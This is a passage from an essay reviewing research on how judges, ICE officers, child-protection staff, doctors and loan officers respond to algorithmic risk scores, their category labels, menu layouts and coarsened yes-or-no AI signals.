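Kentucky judges heard the risk label but not the points behind it, so the jumps in Albright's data may be sensible responses to a coarse label and are not evidence of categorical thinking. The jumps do show that coarse labels affect defendants. Near the cut-off, one extra point, for instance for a lack of verified means of support, could change the label and reduce a defendant's chance of release without money bail by almost 10 percentage points.

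Albright's bail data don't show whether judges overreacted to the labels, because they record what judges decided and not what they believed. To find out, we would need to compare how much risk judges associated with each label with how "low" and "moderate" defendants behaved on average. If judges believed the gap between the groups was wider than it was, the jump would have been too large even for people who knew only the label.

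Another pattern in the same data looks even more like thinking in categories. Judges became steadily less lenient as scores rose from 0 to 5, but were about equally lenient toward defendants with scores from 6 to 13. A defendant with a pending case and several other risk factors could therefore expect much the same treatment as one who was barely in the "moderate" band.

Albright suggests that the judges could not tell these people apart. A judge on the phone quickly realises when a defendant has almost no criminal history. A defendant with several risk factors requires a longer conversation, and the factors are hard to add up by ear. Alternatively, the judges may have heard enough to distinguish a 6 from a 13 but stopped listening once they heard "moderate". Only this second explanation would be categorical thinking. The court's records do not show what anyone said on the calls, so they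 cannot settle which explanation is right. A court could find out by giving a random half of its judges the points as well as the label.

### COMPAS scores in Broward County

COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, might offer a better test because it produces a number as well as a label. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) describes its scores as whole numbers from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the scores and criminal records of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which allowed researchers to look for jumps between scores of 4 and 5 and between 7 and 8.

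The economist Bo Cowgill did so in a 2018 paper, *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion*. Albright cites it as evidence that abrupt changes in risk labels affect criminal proceedings, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes the result as a "non-trivial effect at score class breakpoints". It remains unclear whether the judges in Broward County saw the scores or only the labels. If they saw "7, medium" for one defendant and "8, high" for another, this would be the closest courtroom equivalent of Wang's cupcakes, where people reacted to a coloured label although they knew the calorie count. If they saw only the label, Cowgill's jumps have the same explanation as Kentucky's, which is that the judges couldn't see how close the scores were.

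Even if the judges did see the numbers, the result would need to be interpreted with caution. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) calls the COMPAS numbers decile scores, which means that each number is already a category covering a tenth of a comparison group. Two people with scores of 7 and 8 may be almost identical, or almost two-tenths of the ranking apart. With only ten possible scores, a researcher also can't fit the lines on either side of a cut-off very precisely.

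The labels may also have had practical consequences. According to *Equal Confusion Fairness*, the tool's guide for practitioners says that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. A judge who knew this would have had a reason to treat a 4 and a 5 differently. A more basic problem is that ProPublica made a mistake when it processed the data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, it is unclear whether Cowgill corrected the mistake, or whether a correction would change the result. The paper also says it is unclear how far judges used the scores when they set bail.

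Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, in *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, collected more than ten thousand court records from before and after Broward County adopted COMPAS, and examined whether judges sentenced people to confinement. People labelled "low" were much less likely to be sentenced to confinement than comparable people before COMPAS, and people labelled "high" were much more likely to be. Confinement became less common overall for both Black and white defendants. But the scores reflected existing racial inequities, and the gap between the two groups widened.

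We would expect this result whether judges took the labels seriously or ignored them and used the numbers. The study compares whole bands across two periods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a cut-off, and other changes in the county's courts between them could have contributed. It is also unclear how the scores could have affected sentencing, since the county uses COMPAS mainly before trial. A high score may have kept a defendant in jail until trial, making a conviction more likely.

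### Judges who discounted the score for young defendants

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies. The guidelines recommended diversion, a sentence other than jail or prison, for defendants who scored below a cut-off. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019; journal version 2024) compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. Those below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

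The study's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports a jump of 1.75 months (standard error 0.8), compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. Virginia's cut-off changed the "low risk" label and the recommendation at the same time. There was no earlier period in which judges had one without the other, so the subtraction that Albright used in Kentucky is impossible here.

The jump is large for a tool that predicts so weakly. If you picked one person who went on to commit another felony and one who didn't, Virginia's score would rank the first as riskier only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more information about each defendant, and it was right 59% of the time. Two people on either side of the cut-off differ very little in expected risk, so the score can hardly justify much difference in their sentences.

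Judges nevertheless diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the guidelines recommended it. They were systematically lenient with young defendants, who tended to have high risk scores because youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac compared people with the same risk score and recommended sentence, adjusting for which judge heard the case. Young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than older ones. Women's sentences were about 12% shorter than men's, and Black defendants' sentences were about 13% longer than those of other defendants.

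The leniency towards young defendants was not necessarily under-reliance, because judges have long given young people lighter sentences on the grounds that they are less responsible for what they do. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that prison would be unjust. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older ones. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increase would have been 15 points. The longer sentences for Black defendants are harder to defend, because the same argument about responsibility doesn't apply.

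The judges had their own category, "young", in addition to the tool's. Stevenson and Doleac's comparison shows that they gave the score less weight when it conflicted with a distinction they already considered important, so even a strong label does not always determine the decision. The comparison doesn't show whether the leniency toward young defendants ended abruptly at a certain age, as it did in Pennsylvania, or faded gradually.

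There is also a hint about the role of blame in Virginia. The state introduced another tool, for people convicted of sex offences, that could lengthen recommended sentences but not shorten them. Just above its cut-off, the upper limit of the recommended range rose and sentences were 34% longer. Yet average sentences for sex offenders fell after the tool was introduced, because judges became more lenient with people who had low scores, without any new recommendation to do so.

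In interviews, many judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they suffered more for releasing someone who reoffended than for locking up someone who would not have. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score acted as a "political shield" because it was a second opinion that a judge could point to. If so, a reassuring score can reduce blame even when the tool makes no recommendation, which supports the broader form of the liability explanation. Stevenson and Doleac also consider whether the scores led judges to think that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had believed. They find this explanation less satisfying, because the tool only ranked offenders and did not estimate how many would reoffend.

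### Large jumps and small averages

These jumps seem to conflict with the most recent overview of the field. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal courts and concluded that such tools have had "at most modest effects" on judges' decisions. It gives particular weight to the Dane County experiment, in which the tool did not significantly change how often judges made either kind of mistake about who would reoffend. An earlier review of 22 observational studies found small reductions in incarceration, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

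Part of the explanation is that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite neither Albright's study nor Cowgill's. More importantly, an average over all cases can hide large effects on some of them. In Virginia, the tool had almost no net effect on incarceration for nonviolent offenders, because sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high ones. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that judges had ignored the tool. Studies of averages are likely to miss a category effect, because the labels would push decisions in opposite directions.

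Results also depend on which outcome is measured. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that reforms meant to keep low-risk people out of jail had little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky and Virginia. The Kentucky finding is compatible with Albright's results, because Albright measured whether a judge required money bail in the first decision, and some of the people who avoided it under the law would have paid and gone home anyway. Judges could also revise their decisions if a defendant had not paid within 24 hours.

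Elsewhere, adopting a risk score did reduce detention. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers) used a regression discontinuity to compare defendants booked into a Texas jail shortly before and after the date the score came into use. Release without money bail increased and pretrial detention fell, mainly among poor defendants. This design measures the effect of the whole system, including the scores, the labels and any advice that came with them, so it can't show which part judges responded to.

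Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see no sign that judges rely too much on these tools. They cite frequent overrides and Stevenson and Doleac's finding that judges in Virginia used the scores less over time. The decline is good evidence against growing dependence. Frequent overrides are weaker evidence, because a judge can reject most recommendations and still give too much weight to a label in the rest. Kentucky's judges departed from the law's recommendation more than half the time but were still markedly more lenient with defendants who had 5 points than with those who had 6.

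## When the category decides which options are open

Risk labels sort the people a decision is about. Whoever designs the form or screen must also sort the possible decisions, listing some separately, grouping others under one heading and leaving some out. This sorting can change what a judge or doctor chooses even when the facts of the case stay the same.

### Spreading choices across groups

Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) studied partition dependence in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*. People tend to spread money or choices over the groups they see, so splitting one group into several smaller ones increases its total share.

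In one experiment, graduate students divided a university's financial aid among families in six income brackets. Some students saw five brackets for incomes up to $75,000 and one for everything higher. Others saw one bracket for incomes up to $75,000 and five for higher incomes. The first group gave 95.9% of the money to families with incomes up to $75,000, while the second gave them 47.7%.

Xing, Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with 121 people at Wesleyan University (*Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, 2020) and found almost the same shares for the poorer families, 94.7% in the first version and 49.4% in the second. An even split across the six brackets would have given these families 83% and 17%. Participants gave them more than that in both versions, so they cared about need, but redrawing the brackets still shifted 45% of the budget.

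Participants may have assumed that the university had a good reason for its brackets. In a second experiment, Xing and colleagues therefore showed 98 people both sets of brackets and used the last digit of each person's student number to decide which set they filled in. These participants could see that their brackets were arbitrary, but they still showed clear partition dependence. Similarly, in Wang's air-conditioner experiment, the cut-offs kept most of their influence even when people had picked them at random.

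The effect also appears when people estimate probabilities. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, give an example of two ways to ask the same question about next week's weather. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day may think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start from a probability of one half. If they are asked whether the hottest day will be Sunday, they may think of seven days and start from one seventh. By the same logic, a caseworker might think harm more likely when a screen lists three kinds of harm and "no harm" than when it lists only "harm" and "no harm".

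Partition dependence is more reliable in some settings than in others. Ding and Feldman repeated several experiments from 2003, using 603 American participants, and found the effect in most of the probability judgements, though it was weaker than in the original. They found no consistent support for it in the one experiment where people had to act on their estimate by choosing a bet. Xing and colleagues describe three failed attempts to reproduce an experiment from Fox and colleagues' 2005 paper in which people took sweets from bowls, although Ding and Feldman report that another replication of that paper succeeded.

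Professionals may be less susceptible, because Fox and colleagues found weaker effects among people with relevant experience or strong preferences. But a personal stake in the decision didn't make the Wesleyan participants less susceptible. Those who received financial aid gave somewhat more to poorer families, but the brackets influenced them about as much as they influenced everyone else.

### Menus for a single choice

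A caseworker usually has to pick a single action. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein tested whether grouping still matters when people can choose only one option. They showed 299 people menus of six items, such as three animal charities and three environmental ones. Each menu listed the three items of one kind on separate lines and put the other three together on one line. Participants could read all six names in either version and wrote down the one they wanted. Some then received their choice or had a donation made in their name.

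Across four such menus, people were 36 percentage points more likely to choose a kind of item when items of that kind were listed on separate lines rather than together on one. For example, 85.4% chose an animal charity when the animal charities were on separate lines, compared with 52.9% when they shared a line. In another experiment, the share choosing one of three riskier gambles rose from 7% to 22% when each had its own border on the screen.

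One possible reason is that people pay more attention to items on separate lines. If so, a separate line should make an unpleasant item less popular, because people would dwell on what they disliked about it. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this with household chores and found the opposite. Indoor chores made up 82% of choices when each had its own line and 44% when they shared one.

Another explanation fit the results better. People seem to treat the layout of a menu as a clue to what others normally pick. On average, they estimated that items on separate lines were 23 percentage points more popular with other participants, and these beliefs statistically accounted for about half of the effect on choice. The causation could also run the other way, since people who want something may assume that others want it too, but the results were similar whether participants estimated popularity before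 or after choosing.

If a hospital's software lists three tests separately and puts the rest under "other", a doctor may reasonably take those three as the usual ones. That amounts to a recommendation, even if the designer only wanted to save space. It is good advice only if the designer based the layout on knowledge of which tests suit the doctor's patients. A researcher who counts only how often doctors accept or override explicit recommendations will miss this influence.

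### When doctors get an extra option

Adding an option, like regrouping existing ones, can change how people see a choice. In *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) asked 287 family doctors in Ontario about a patient with osteoarthritis. Half could start the patient on one new drug or on none, while the others could choose between two similar drugs or none. When there was one drug, 72% of doctors prescribed it, but only 53% prescribed either drug when there were two, even though an extra option should, if anything, make prescribing more likely.

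Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that some doctors chose neither drug because they found it hard to decide between them. They found similar patterns among neurologists and neurosurgeons ranking patients for surgery, and among legislators deciding whether to close a hospital. Even so, they called such biases "often mild", according to the Stanford University News Service summary *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*.

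Newer evidence points the other way. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 American doctors an updated version of the osteoarthritis case and a new case about back pain. In the back pain case, a doctor had begun to order an opioid when an alert suggested one or more anti-inflammatory drugs instead. Each percentage below is the share of doctors who switched from the existing plan to a suggested alternative.

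| Case | One alternative | Two or more alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hip osteoarthritis | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Both cases | 44.0% | 62.1% |

(Altinger and colleagues report the 1995 result as a fall from 47% to 28%, as if the original percentages had referred to doctors who did not prescribe. The gap is 19 points either way.)

Doctors who picked at random would also have switched more often as alternatives were added, from half the time with one to two-thirds with two and four-fifths with four. But in the back-pain case, 55.2% of doctors switched with two alternatives, 58.8% with three and 55.2% with four. Altinger and colleagues suggest that doctors may have mentally divided the options into anti-inflammatory drugs and everything else, and taken the longer list as a sign of what the alert's designers favoured. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors were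 11 percentage points less likely to choose aggressive treatments when those were grouped on one line and the preferred treatments were listed on separate lines.

The trial is larger than the 1995 survey of family doctors, whose result another team had already failed to reproduce. But the trial's two groups differed more than one would expect from random assignment: women made up 58% of the doctors who saw one alternative and 41% of the others. Altinger and colleagues also told doctors that there was no single right answer, so the extra switching can't be counted as over-reliance or as a correction of under-reliance. The trial does show that a designer who names a second drug of the same kind can nearly double how often doctors accept an alert.

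### An immigration tool that stopped recommending release

The designers of an advice system can also remove an option from its recommendations. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a risk tool when they decide whether to detain someone. According to an analysis by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020), the tool rates a person's risk to public safety as low, medium or high, gives a similar rating for flight risk, and then makes a recommendation that officers and their supervisors can affirm or override. From around February 2015 the tool could no longer recommend bond, and from around June 2017 it could no longer recommend release.

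*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) studied the second change by comparing decisions just before and just after 5 June 2017, when the tool lost the option to recommend release and could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor. The share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%.

Officers could still release people, so they could have made up for the missing recommendation by overriding "detain" in cases where the tool would once have recommended release. Hausman found that they overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, although the tool now recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who released someone.

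Before the change, ICE officers had overridden the tool's release recommendations well over half the time, but almost never its detention recommendations. A general tendency to trust the tool should have made them accept both kinds of advice. They may have wanted to detain most people anyway, and treated a release recommendation as permission to release the few they were willing to let go. The pattern was milder among judges in Virginia, who, as Hausman notes, overrode 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of recommendations against it.

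The missing option may not explain the whole fall, because ICE changed other parts of the tool on the same day. It altered the flight-risk scores, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations. An officer may have detained someone because the tool showed a higher flight risk. ICE also cut by two-thirds how often the tool referred cases to a supervisor without recommending an answer.

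The officers also answer to their supervisors, and may have taken the change as an instruction to detain more people. Hausman describes the change as a policy decision that ICE carried out through software, and suggests that agencies should make such changes openly. An officer who obeys such an instruction is not misjudging risk, even if the policy is wrong.

Kentucky's law isolates the effect of the recommendation better than the ICE case does, because it added a release recommendation without changing the scores. To do the same for ICE, a researcher would need a period in which the tool could no longer recommend release but the scores and the rate of referral stayed the same. The tool's influence may also have varied. According to HSToday, a trade publication, an inspector general found that ICE officials did not consistently use the tool or act on its recommendations.

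### Scores that set a default in child protection

Child-protection agencies receive many more reports of possible abuse or neglect than they can investigate. Staff "screen in" the reports they want investigated and "screen out" the rest. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a high score makes investigation the default, so it goes ahead unless someone takes an extra step to stop it.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, describes the county's tool, which predicts two things for each child in a report: the chance of another report and the chance that the authorities will place the child outside the home. It converts each prediction to a score from 1 to 20, and the call worker sees only the highest score for any child. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool flags the report, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

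A technical fault let Fogliato and colleagues test how workers handled bad advice. Some of the tool's inputs wrongly came back as zero, so it sometimes showed a score that was too high or too low. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, presumably because they also had the caller's account and the family's records. They avoided dismissing reports whose risk the tool had underestimated. In flagged cases they showed a slight tendency towards automation bias, but still overrode most of the mistaken recommendations.

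Even that slight tendency may have little to do with whether workers believe the score. A worker who thinks a flag is mistaken may still investigate to avoid having to ask a supervisor, or to avoid blame if the child is later harmed.

The way the tool combines its scores allows a partial test. Suppose one child has a placement score of 18 and a re-referral score of 12, while another has 14 and 18. The worker sees an 18 for both, but only the first report has a flag. If workers screened in reports like the first more often, the displayed number could not explain the difference. The flag or the need for a supervisor's approval might, but the families may also differ in ways the worker can see in their records. To separate the effects of the flag and the approval requirement, the county would have to flag some reports without requiring approval.

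Staff in other counties have more freedom in how they use a score. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States where a score from 1 to 20 was meant to support screening decisions without dictating them. For technical reasons, screening teams could see the score only in morning sessions, so Haim and Vaithianathan compared morning and afternoon decisions, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023.

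Teams with access to the score screened in fewer low-risk reports and sent more of those they did screen in to a less intrusive track. The effects were small and faded over time. The score had no such effect on higher-risk reports, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a high score alone led staff to investigate. Staff also had a good reason to depart from the score, because it did not reflect what the caller had just alleged.

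In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial in which teams could consult a similar tool for some of 4,681 cases. Teams did not have to look at the score or act on it, but they consulted the tool in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 6 percentage points, or 29%, among children whose teams had access to the tool. These teams did not investigate more families overall, or investigate high-scoring children more often.

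The benefit seems to have come from better use of other information. The teams' notes show that when they had the tool, they paid more attention to new elements of the allegation, to every child in the report and to which adult had custody. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams the work of piecing together the family's history. This is an effect of workload and attention, and it doesn't depend on dividing the scores into categories.

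Grimon and Mills also estimated the effect of requiring the county to investigate every child above a certain score. They concluded that such a rule was unlikely to help, because teams with the tool were already good at recognising high-scoring children who would come to little harm, and the rule would send investigators to those families too. The same concern applies more weakly to Allegheny's default, which permits exceptions but makes them harder. However, the estimate comes from a trial without a default, and a county whose staff often missed dangerous cases might gain from one.

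### Narrowing the options to a list of plausible answers

Taking options away can improve decisions if most of the discarded options are wrong. Some AI systems do this with a prediction set, a short list of plausible answers instead of a single best guess. The designers use past cases to adjust how long the lists are, so that a chosen share, such as 95%, contain the right answer.

Suppose that a doctor has to choose among ten skin conditions and is right 70% of the time without help. A system now narrows the ten to about three, and the doctor must choose from the list. The doctor's accuracy becomes:

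share of lists with the right answer × doctor's accuracy on those lists

If the doctor is right 80% of the time when the answer is on the list, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 80%, or 76%, and the list has helped. If the shorter list raises accuracy only to 72% in those cases, the result is 68.4%, which is worse than no list at all. The doctor needs to reach about 74% to break even. (These figures are invented.)

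Narrowing the options therefore helps most when it removes wrong answers the doctor would otherwise have chosen. Removing seven conditions the doctor would never have considered doesn't make the decision easier.

A doctor who must choose from the system's list is certain to be wrong when the list omits the right diagnosis, which would happen for 50 of 1,000 patients. If the doctor would have diagnosed 30 of those 50 correctly alone, the system causes 30 new mistakes that the doctor can't prevent by overriding it. Letting the doctor go outside the list would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would also let the doctor reject lists that contain the right diagnosis. Which rule is better depends on how well the doctor can tell whether the right diagnosis is on the list.

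The promised 95% is also an average, so the rate can be much lower for a small group. Suppose one patient in twenty has a rare condition. If the list contains the right answer for 97% of the other patients but only 57% of those with the rare condition, the overall rate is still 95%.

Partition dependence suggests a further risk for doctors who see a list without probabilities. If a list contains one dangerous condition and two harmless ones, a doctor may start by giving each about a one-in-three chance, even if the system's estimate for the dangerous one is 5%. Splitting the harmless conditions into four entries would lower that starting point to one in five, even though nothing about the patient has changed.

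## A yes-or-no signal compared with an exact score

Suppose a bank's AI system estimates that a loan applicant has a 55% chance of repaying on time. The loan officer's screen could show "55%" or "Yes, this applicant's score is above 50". The second message contains less information, because it would be the same for an applicant at 95%. A perfect reasoner could never expect to decide better with the second message, but Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) argue in *Calibrated Coarsening* that real loan officers can decide better with it if the cut-off is in the right place.

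### How less information can help

In Dreyfuss and Hoong's model, a person forms an opinion of a case from the file and combines it with the AI's signal. The model's benchmark is an ideal reasoner who has the same file and the exact score, and weights both correctly. The person and the ideal reasoner agree when the score is very high or very low. In between, there may be a range of scores at which the ideal reasoner would approve a loan and the person would refuse it, or the reverse. Coarsening the score into categories merges that range with neighbouring scores on which they agree, so the person can no longer treat the two sets of scores differently.

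Suppose the AI has already used everything in the file, so the ideal reasoner approves everyone with a score above 50%. A loan officer instead averages the AI's score with their own estimate and approves if the result is above 50%. If the officer's estimate for an applicant is 40%, they approve only if the AI's score is above 60%. The officer therefore wrongly refuses such applicants when their scores are between 50% and 60%.

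Now the bank replaces the number with "yes" for scores above 50% and "no" for the rest. Suppose the "yes" applicants' scores average 75% and the "no" applicants' scores average 30%, and the officer uses these averages in place of the exact scores. The table shows three applicants whom the officer puts at 40%.

| AI score | Ideal decision | Officer's belief with the exact score | Officer's belief with yes or no |
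|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Refuse | 37.5%, refuses | 35%, refuses |
| 55% | Approve | 47.5%, refuses | 57.5%, approves |
| 80% | Approve | 60%, approves | 57.5%, approves |

The signal corrects the decision on the second applicant, who now gets the same message as the third. The pull towards a category's average caused mistakes for the caseworker described earlier, but here it makes up for a different mistake, giving the AI too little weight.

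Merging scores into a yes-or-no signal can make an officer with a firmer opinion override a recommendation they would have accepted with an exact score. If the officer's own estimate is 20%, an exact score of 90% would bring the average to 55%, enough for approval, but a "yes" brings it only to 47.5%. With these invented numbers, the officer follows the signal when their own estimate is between 25% and 70%, and ignores it otherwise. Whether the signal helps overall depends on how many cases fall in each range, so only an experiment can settle it.

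A yes-or-no signal can also correct over-reliance. Suppose the officer knows something unfavourable about an applicant that the AI doesn't, and so should approve only if the score is above 65%. An officer who trusts the AI too much might approve at anything above 55%. If the cut-off is 65%, scores between 55% and 65% produce a "no", and the officer refuses. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a designer who knows the person's own reading of a case can always find a single cut-off that works better than the exact score, unless the person already weighs the evidence perfectly. Severe neglect of the AI is harder to correct than excessive trust. Someone who would refuse without the AI and gives it very little weight may refuse even after a "yes". The designer must then raise the cut-off until a "yes" is strong enough evidence to change the decision.

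### Where to put the cut-off

A designer rarely knows what each loan officer thinks of each application, so the designer usually has to use one cut-off for all of them. Raising that cut-off from 50% to 70% turns a "yes" into a "no" for every applicant who scores between the two. It also changes which officers follow the signal, because a "yes" becomes more convincing and a "no" less so.

Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best cut-off is roughly the score at which one would approve on the AI's evidence alone. Small changes in the cut-off should barely change who follows the signal, since few people would obey a cut-off at 50% and ignore one at 52%. The cut-off should therefore be chosen to give the right advice to the people who follow the signal. If their cases are typical, the signal should recommend approval whenever the AI's evidence alone would justify it. The approximation is worse if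 many people are close to ignoring the signal, or if the followers' cases are unusual. The second problem does not arise when the person's own reading adds nothing to the AI's score.

The right score is not always 50%. A lender should approve a loan if:

chance of repayment × gain from a repaid loan > chance of default × loss from a default

If a bank earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $3,000 on a default, it breaks even at a 75% chance of repayment. If it set the cut-off for a "yes" at 50%, it would attach a "yes" to many loans on which it should expect to lose money.

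### An experiment with loan specialists

In late 2024, Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the idea on 149 American loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists judged simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit, whose records show who repaid on time. Each application gave the size of the loan and its yearly payments, the applicant's age, income and time in their job, and three credit scores. The AI model had these details and more. Specialists earned 10 cents for each correct approval or refusal, so the best cut-off under the theory was 50%.

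After ten practice decisions, every specialist made ten decisions in each of five formats, in random order.

| Format | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| Exact score | 70% |
| Yes or no, cut at 30% | 69% |
| Yes or no, cut at 50% | 74% |
| Yes or no, cut at 70% | 67% |

Approving every applicant would have been correct 66% of the time. Approving only those with an AI score above 50% would have been correct 82% of the time, the best possible result with the information available.

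The signal cut at 50% beat the exact score by 4 percentage points (standard error 1.7) and no AI by 6. Dreyfuss and Hoong write in their introduction that the signal closed 40% of the gap between the exact score and the ideal, although the averages imply about a third, or 4 points out of 12. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the signal than with the exact score, taking 42.6 seconds per application. The exact score was not significantly better than no AI.

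Specialists did no better with the other two cut-offs than with no AI, so simplicity alone can't explain the gain. They knew each cut-off and took it into account. They approved more applicants after a "no" when the cut-off was 70% than when it was 30%, because a "no" at 70% was a weaker warning. But they still couldn't make the distinctions they needed. At the 70% cut-off, applicants at 60% and 10% both got a "no", although only the second should have been refused. Applicants at 40% and 95% both got a "yes" when the cut-off was 30%.

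The yes-or-no signal's advantage over the exact score is less certain than its advantage over no AI. More than a third of the participants came from the freelancing site Upwork or the survey platform Prolific. Without them, the lead over the exact score was still 4 points but was no longer significant at the 5% level. After adjustment for differences between the applications, the lead was 1.8 points, compared with 2.9 points in the full sample. The lead over no AI remained significant.

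### Why specialists neglected the exact score

A specialist's own reading of the application added no predictive information to the AI's score, so the best policy was always to follow the score. Specialists who had the exact score fell 12 points short of that policy, which is clear under-reliance. Most of them approved applications when they believed the chance of repayment was above 50% and refused otherwise, as the payments encouraged them to do. Their mistakes therefore came mainly from giving their own reading too much weight when they estimated that chance.

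The 50% signal helped most when the AI's score was between 34% and 66%. Dreyfuss and Hoong's breakdown implies that, among applicants in this range who went on to repay, specialists approved 73% with the signal, 58% with the exact score and 67% with no AI. They may have treated a score of 55% as a reason for doubt but a "yes" as a reason to approve. The signal therefore made them more likely to accept the AI's advice where accepting it was useful. It did not help when specialists themselves put the applicant's chance of repaying at 33% or less. They were then correct about 58% of the time, whether they saw the signal, the exact score or no AI advice.

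One possible cause of the neglect is double counting. The specialist and the AI both use the applicant's credit scores, but the specialist may treat the two opinions as based on separate evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that someone who does this can make worse decisions with an informative AI signal than with none. However, when Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the specialists separately for double counting, the results did not predict who benefited from the signal.

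A test of trust in machines was more informative. Specialists estimated the chance that a bicycle was defective after a human inspector flagged it, and again after an AI system with the same error rate flagged it. The 36 specialists who trusted the machine most relative to the inspector did 2.7 points worse with the 50% signal than with the exact score, a difference that could easily be chance. The other 113 did 4.4 points better with the signal. The difference between the groups was statistically significant and is what one would expect if coarsening mainly helps people who neglect the score.

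The experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from merging the scores or from the word "yes". One format showed a number without a verdict, and the other showed "Yes" or "No" without the applicant's score. Many specialists may have read "Yes" as advice to approve. Researchers would need another format that showed both the exact score and the "Yes" or "No" to separate the two explanations. That format would also let them test for categorical thinking, which they can't do with this experiment.

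People sometimes neglect an AI recommendation even when it has only two possible values. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21, then saw an AI system's answer of "Over 21" or "Under 21", which was right 76.3% of the time. Participants' beliefs were on the correct side 61.8% of the time before they saw the answer and 66.2% afterwards. This improvement was less than a third of what they would have gained by always adopting the system's answer.

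### One cut-off for everyone, or one each

With the 50% signal, male specialists' accuracy was 9.5 points higher than with no AI, while female specialists' was 2.6 points higher. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that men may be more willing to adopt AI advice. Less experienced specialists gained 7.2 points and more experienced ones 3.7, but that difference was not statistically significant.

These differences suggest that a personal cut-off might work better than a shared one. Dreyfuss and Hoong used each specialist's decisions to build a statistical model of how that person combined their own reading with the AI's signal, then used it to simulate the person's decisions on 1,000 further applications. They predicted that 55% of specialists would do best with the cut-off at 50%, 30% with it at 70%, and 15% with it at 30%. Giving each person their best cut-off would add a predicted 2.5 points to average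 accuracy. The forecast is based on only ten decisions per person in each format, and Dreyfuss and Hoong had not yet tested it on new decisions.

Letting people choose the format might not achieve the same gain. At the end of the experiment, 69 specialists chose the exact score for their remaining decisions, 45 chose a yes-or-no signal and 35 chose no AI. About half of those who had done best with a yes-or-no format still chose the exact score. Those who chose a yes-or-no signal could set their own cut-off, and they tended to set it above 50%, perhaps because lenders learn to look for clearly good applicants. They were willing to give up an average of 3.8 cents of each 10-cent bonus for the signal, while those who chose the exact score would give up 2.5 cents for it.

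### When people know something the AI doesn't

Hiding the exact score did little harm in the loan experiment because specialists had no useful information of their own. Suppose instead that a loan officer learns that an applicant may soon lose their job, and that such news is twice as common among people who default as among people who repay. The officer should convert the AI's percentage into odds and halve them:

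- Score of 51%: the odds fall from 1.04 to 0.52, a 34% chance of repayment, so refuse.
- Score of 95%: the odds fall from 19 to 9.5, a 90% chance, so approve.
- "Yes", with an average of 75%: the odds fall from 3 to 1.5, a 60% chance, so approve.

An officer who sees only the "yes" approves both applicants, even though the first should be refused. The officer can't tell from the label that the first case was nearly a tie, and in near-ties the officer's own information should decide.

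In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found no benefit from replacing an exact score with a few levels, even though people had access to information the AI lacked. In their study, 2,000 online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. Participants were right 68.9% of the time without the AI, 72.3% with its exact score, and 72.5% when the score was reduced to three levels. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

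These participants also neglected the exact score. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to copy its answer. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants neglected the score almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own judgment, not because they distrusted the AI. In an earlier stage of the study, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

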